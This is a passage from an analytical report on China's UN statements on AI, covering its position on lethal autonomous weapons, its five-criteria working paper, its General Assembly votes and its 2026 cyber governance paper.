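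The 2024 session paper casts some doubt on that explanation, because it shows that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs can be specific in this format when it wants to be. On nuclear weapons, the ministry asked for a treaty or political statement on mutual no-first-use, and for a legal instrument protecting states without nuclear weapons. It also wanted the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to cut them in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally binding manner". On outer space, it supported a legal instrument on arms control.

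But governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons and outer space for decades, and China could take its requests from positions it had held for years. The demands would also require little change from China, which already has a no-first-use policy and has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. The 2024 paragraphs on oceans and young people are about as general as the one on AI. The AI passages are fairly specific about institutions, with the ministry asking for a dialogue, negotiations and an agency, but vague about what the rules should be.

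The longer Chinese texts give some support to Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło. The action plan has thirteen points but no deadlines, thresholds or penalties, so lack of space is probably not the only reason for the absence of obligations. Yet other governments' AI declarations from these years are often just as loose, and the United States and its allies also agreed to the non-binding Compact. A more definite text was possible, however. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it.

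They overstate their case when they list data governance among the subjects that China leaves out. In the 2024 session paper, which they quote, the ministry asked for common standards on global data security. Their point about surveillance is stronger. The ministry did not discuss China's own use of AI to monitor people in the 2023 proposal, the Initiative or the 2024 paper. A general style does not explain that omission, because the same ministry specifically opposed mass surveillance of other states in 2020.

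On balance, the vagueness about rules suits China, and some of it is probably deliberate, but the study does not establish how much. A better test would apply the same method to American, Indian and Brazilian speeches on AI and score each passage on whether it includes an obligation, a deadline or a means of enforcement.

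## Autonomous weapons and military AI: what the papers leave to other documents

China's position on lethal autonomous weapons is in its submissions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and its statements to the First Committee. China did not mention these weapons in its session papers of 2016, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2024, although it was presenting its views on them in Geneva throughout this period. Of the two related documents, the October 2021 paper leaves out AI, though the Foreign Ministry published a whole position paper on military AI two months later. The other, the 2023 proposal, has three passages on AI, none of them about weapons.

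### How the position developed

*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (China, 2016), from December 2016, three months after that year's session paper, was quite critical of autonomous weapons. China doubted that they could distinguish soldiers from civilians and called them "incapable of proportionate decisions". It also expected them to make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. China supported a binding protocol on their use, like the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, and asked states to be cautious until they had found a solution.

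In the same text, China insisted that states agree on a definition before they discuss anything else, a condition it has kept ever since. It also wanted a strict account of the human role in using such weapons, and rejected as too vague the phrase "meaningful human control", which many campaigners want at the centre of a treaty.

In April 2018 China gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) a definition of autonomous weapons based on five features. That month it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them.

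The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in December 2021, covers military AI in general and does not name lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The ministry asked countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It wrote that weapon systems "must be under human control" and that countries must make efforts to ensure humans can suspend them at any time. The demand about suspension is weaker, since a country could make the effort and still field a weapon that nobody can stop.

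*China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, calls the paper "gibberish" and argues that nothing in it restricts machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. This is overstated, because a serious requirement of human control would restrict them. But the ministry did not define human control, and its phrase is no more precise than the one China had rejected as vague five years earlier.

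China's later texts repeat the demand for human control and add some detail. In April 2025 the ministry submitted *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* under General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI. The paper proposed testing military AI according to its level of risk and asked countries to improve their own laws, but again did not name lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

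China did mention lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in the First Committee in October 2025. In the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), it called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) "the most appropriate forum" for LAWS and supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first agree on how to characterize the weapons and on the scope of regulation. In a working paper for the CCW's November meeting, China (2025) again called the CCW the most appropriate forum and hoped for early progress, but did not mention a treaty.

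China's support for a treaty has therefore become more conditional. In 2016 it already wanted states to agree on a definition first, but a government can check whether they have. There is no similar way to check whether "the conditions are mature", so any government that wants to wait can say they aren't.

The 2026 statements are mostly about human control. In March a defence ministry spokesman, quoted in China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), called for it when a reporter asked about American demands that AI companies allow unrestricted military use of their technology. In June, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), China's disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting that military AI was an "irreversible trend" and that humans should control all relevant weapons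 at all times.

In October Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, gave the First Committee four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), which reports the speech, does not mention any remarks specifically about LAWS.

### What China would ban

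China's most specific text on autonomous weapons is its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for that year's GGE meetings. It divides them into "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The criteria for an unacceptable weapon are the five features from 2018, with small changes.

A loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, is a useful test of the criteria. Suppose an operator sends one to look for armoured vehicles, its software picks the vehicle, and the operator can recall it until the final dive. The table applies the criteria to this munition and to a version without a recall link, which an army might want if it expects the enemy to jam its radios.

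| Criterion | Meaning in the 2022 paper | With recall | Without recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Met | Met |
| Autonomy | "Absence of human intervention and control" during the whole task | Doubtful | Met |
| Impossibility of termination | Once started, "no way to terminate the operation" | Not met | Met |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | Not met | Not met |
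| Evolution | Learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Not met | Not met |

The munition with a recall link clearly meets only one criterion. It is doubtful whether it meets the autonomy criterion, because the software picks the target but an operator can still call off the attack and so has some control. The munition looks for vehicles rather than attacking anything it finds, and its software is fixed and does not learn in flight. It would probably count as acceptable, a category for weapons that humans can suspend at any time and that comply with the laws of war. Each country would judge for itself whether the software is good enough at telling a tank from a tractor.

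Without the recall link, the munition meets three of the criteria, but it still falls outside the proposed ban, which covers only weapons with "all of the five characteristics". It is not acceptable under China's definition either, because nobody can suspend it. The working paper has no rules for weapons that fall between these two categories. Arguably, these weapons need rules most, because armies have a practical reason to build them.

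China wrote that the features of an unacceptable weapon are "not limited to" these five. This could widen the ban by allowing some other feature to make a weapon unacceptable, but it could equally mean that a weapon needs further features besides the five. The sentence proposing the ban covers only weapons that have all the features, and it says only that states "could consider" working towards such a ban.

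In 2022 China proposed fairly light rules for acceptable weapons. It asked for training, risk reduction and tiered regulation, and wrote that each country should choose its own measures. In 2016 it had objected to relying on countries' own legal reviews of new weapons because these vary from state to state and their findings do not bind anyone, an objection that also applies to its 2022 proposal.

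### The argument about definitions

Critics of China's approach object that a treaty with such a narrow definition would require its members to give up almost nothing. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal, because the laws of war prohibit weapons that an army cannot direct at a military objective. Commanders would probably not want one either, because it could attack their own side, nobody could stop it, and it might learn to do things its makers had not expected.

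The protocol on blinding lasers is also narrow, but it is useful. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently and leaves armies free to use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distances. China could cite it in reply, but the comparison is weak because countries were developing blinding lasers when they agreed to the ban. A closer equivalent would be a ban on a type of autonomous weapon that some army wants.

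China has a better argument for settling the definition early. In the 2022 working paper, it pointed out that a reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without deciding whom to kill, that much of the technology has civilian uses, and that a broad ban could weaken legitimate defences. China wanted the GGE to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at equipment. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is very different from a drone that targets people, and countries with large navies would be reluctant to support a treaty that ignored the difference.

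But this does not show that the definition has to come before the negotiations. Governments often settle definitions during treaty talks, because they will accept a broader or narrower definition depending on what the treaty would require of them. Insisting on the definition first also lets any state delay negotiations, since the GGE works by consensus.

By September 2026 the condition had been partly met. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining LAWS, though the text was not yet public. The CCW has about that many members, so China presumably accepted the text. Lex International, a Geneva funding organization, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of treaty negotiations but did not name China.

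The agreement did not lead to treaty negotiations. The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise to keep talking for two more years, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States left open whether any future measures would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Neither account presents China as the main obstacle or indicates that it pushed for negotiations.

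### How China voted

The General Assembly has had a resolution on LAWS every year since 2023. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) announced the first. The totals below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LAWS | 164–5–8 | 152 for | Abstained in committee |
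| 2024 | LAWS | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Not confirmed |
| 2025 | LAWS | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained on at least ten paragraphs; whole text not confirmed |
| 2026 | LAWS | 163 for (stage not confirmed) | – | Not confirmed |
| 2024 | Military AI | – | Adopted | Not confirmed |
| 2025 | Military AI | 163–5–5 | – | For at least four paragraphs; whole text not confirmed |
| 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 115–8–44 | – | Not confirmed |

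The most detailed evidence is from 2025, when the First Committee voted on many paragraphs separately. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows China abstaining on ten paragraphs of the LAWS resolution, so China very probably abstained on the whole text too. The United States voted for seven of the ten and against three, apparently because it objected to particular passages, whereas China seems to have objected to the resolution as a whole.

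The choice of forum is a likely reason. The 2024 resolution opened talks on autonomous weapons in New York to all UN members, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed as a first in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Days before the 2025 vote, China had told the First Committee that the subject belonged in the CCW. It also explained its vote, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record of the session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

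China's votes on the military AI resolution fit this reading. It supported at least four paragraphs of the text, including one that the United States opposed. So it does not mind the Assembly discussing military AI in general, and in its April 2025 submission it had welcomed "inclusive platforms" for doing so. It seems to object to moving talks on LAWS from Geneva, where consensus gives each state a veto, to the Assembly, where a majority can decide.

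*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Arms Control Today, 2025) describes a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems, on which 44 states abstained. Whatever China's vote was, Xi Jinping had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was only a political statement, but it is more specific than anything about military AI in the session papers.

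### Why the session papers are silent

No Chinese document explains the omission, so any answer is an inference.

A division of work within the ministry probably doesn't explain why the session papers leave out autonomous weapons. The arms control department handles both military and civilian AI. Its web page, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, lists the submission on military AI alongside the Global AI Governance Initiative and the plan for AI capacity-building. Sun, the head of the department, is also the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The department is also responsible for nuclear weapons and outer space, which the session papers discuss at length, so it could presumably have contributed a sentence on autonomous weapons.

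A division between documents explains the omission of LAWS more plausibly than a division between offices. The ministry may leave LAWS to its CCW submissions because it treats them as a technical matter of conventional arms control. Even China's arms control diplomats leave them out of some general speeches. In October 2022, two months after the UN issued the working paper with the five criteria, Li (2022), in *Statement at the General Debate by H.E. Amb. LI Song*, gave the First Committee a paragraph on AI and its military uses without mentioning LAWS. Their absence from a paper on the UN's whole agenda is not surprising when they are missing even from a speech devoted to disarmament.

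China's preference for the CCW probably reinforces this, since the ministry has little reason to raise LAWS in a General Assembly paper if it wants the Assembly to leave them to the CCW. But the 2016 session paper covers chemical and biological weapons, even though they have their own treaties and meetings. The ministry could also have used a session paper to say that LAWS belong in the CCW.

The papers' loss of detail is a weaker explanation for their omission of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It may have contributed in 2019, but the 2016 and 2018 papers are the most detailed of the series and also omit LAWS, even though the ministry praised the UN's disarmament agenda in 2018.

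A wish to avoid commitment is the least convincing explanation for the omission, although it helps explain China's policy. China abstained on the 2025 paragraphs, attached conditions to a treaty and, like the United States, declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. But it has published its views on LAWS in UN documents since 2016, so leaving them out of a session paper does not conceal them. A sentence on human control would not have committed China to anything new either, because its officials use one in almost every speech on military AI.

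The best-supported explanation for the silence is therefore that China addressed the subject in other documents, with its preference for the CCW as a second reason. The silence does not mean that China had no position or was giving one up.

### AI as a cyber risk

In July 2026, the ministry also submitted a separate paper on cybersecurity, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), to the first full meeting of the UN's Global Mechanism on information and communication technologies, a permanent cybersecurity forum. In the paper, the ministry wrote that AI and other new technologies had increased cyber risks and lowered the threshold for cyberattacks and conflicts between countries.

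This account of AI is more alarming than the one in the 2024 session paper. There the ministry discussed AI mainly as a technology for countries to develop, share and govern, and on digital security it asked for common standards on data. In 2026 it asked for global standards for testing the risks of large AI models, which is more concrete than its 2024 call to give development and security equal weight. It also wanted AI to serve as a "shield" for cybersecurity.

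The ministry was mainly worried about other governments. In the 2018 session paper it had asked for legal instruments against cyberterrorism, but the 2026 cyber paper does not mention terrorists. It opposes cyber aggression by states and attacks on critical infrastructure. The ministry described this infrastructure as serving people's wellbeing and the public interest, but its list includes the defence industry as well as sectors such as energy, transport and finance. Few governments would agree to give an enemy's arms factories the same protection as its water supply during a war.

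The paper also contains a new principle, "digital sovereignty", which the ministry highlighted in its announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). Among other things, it means that countries may choose their own AI technologies, products and services without pressure to take sides. This is partly a sales argument to governments deciding between American and Chinese AI. The ministry combined it with familiar complaints about "over-securitization" and technological monopolies, so much of the argument is about access to AI, even though the paper begins with its dangers.
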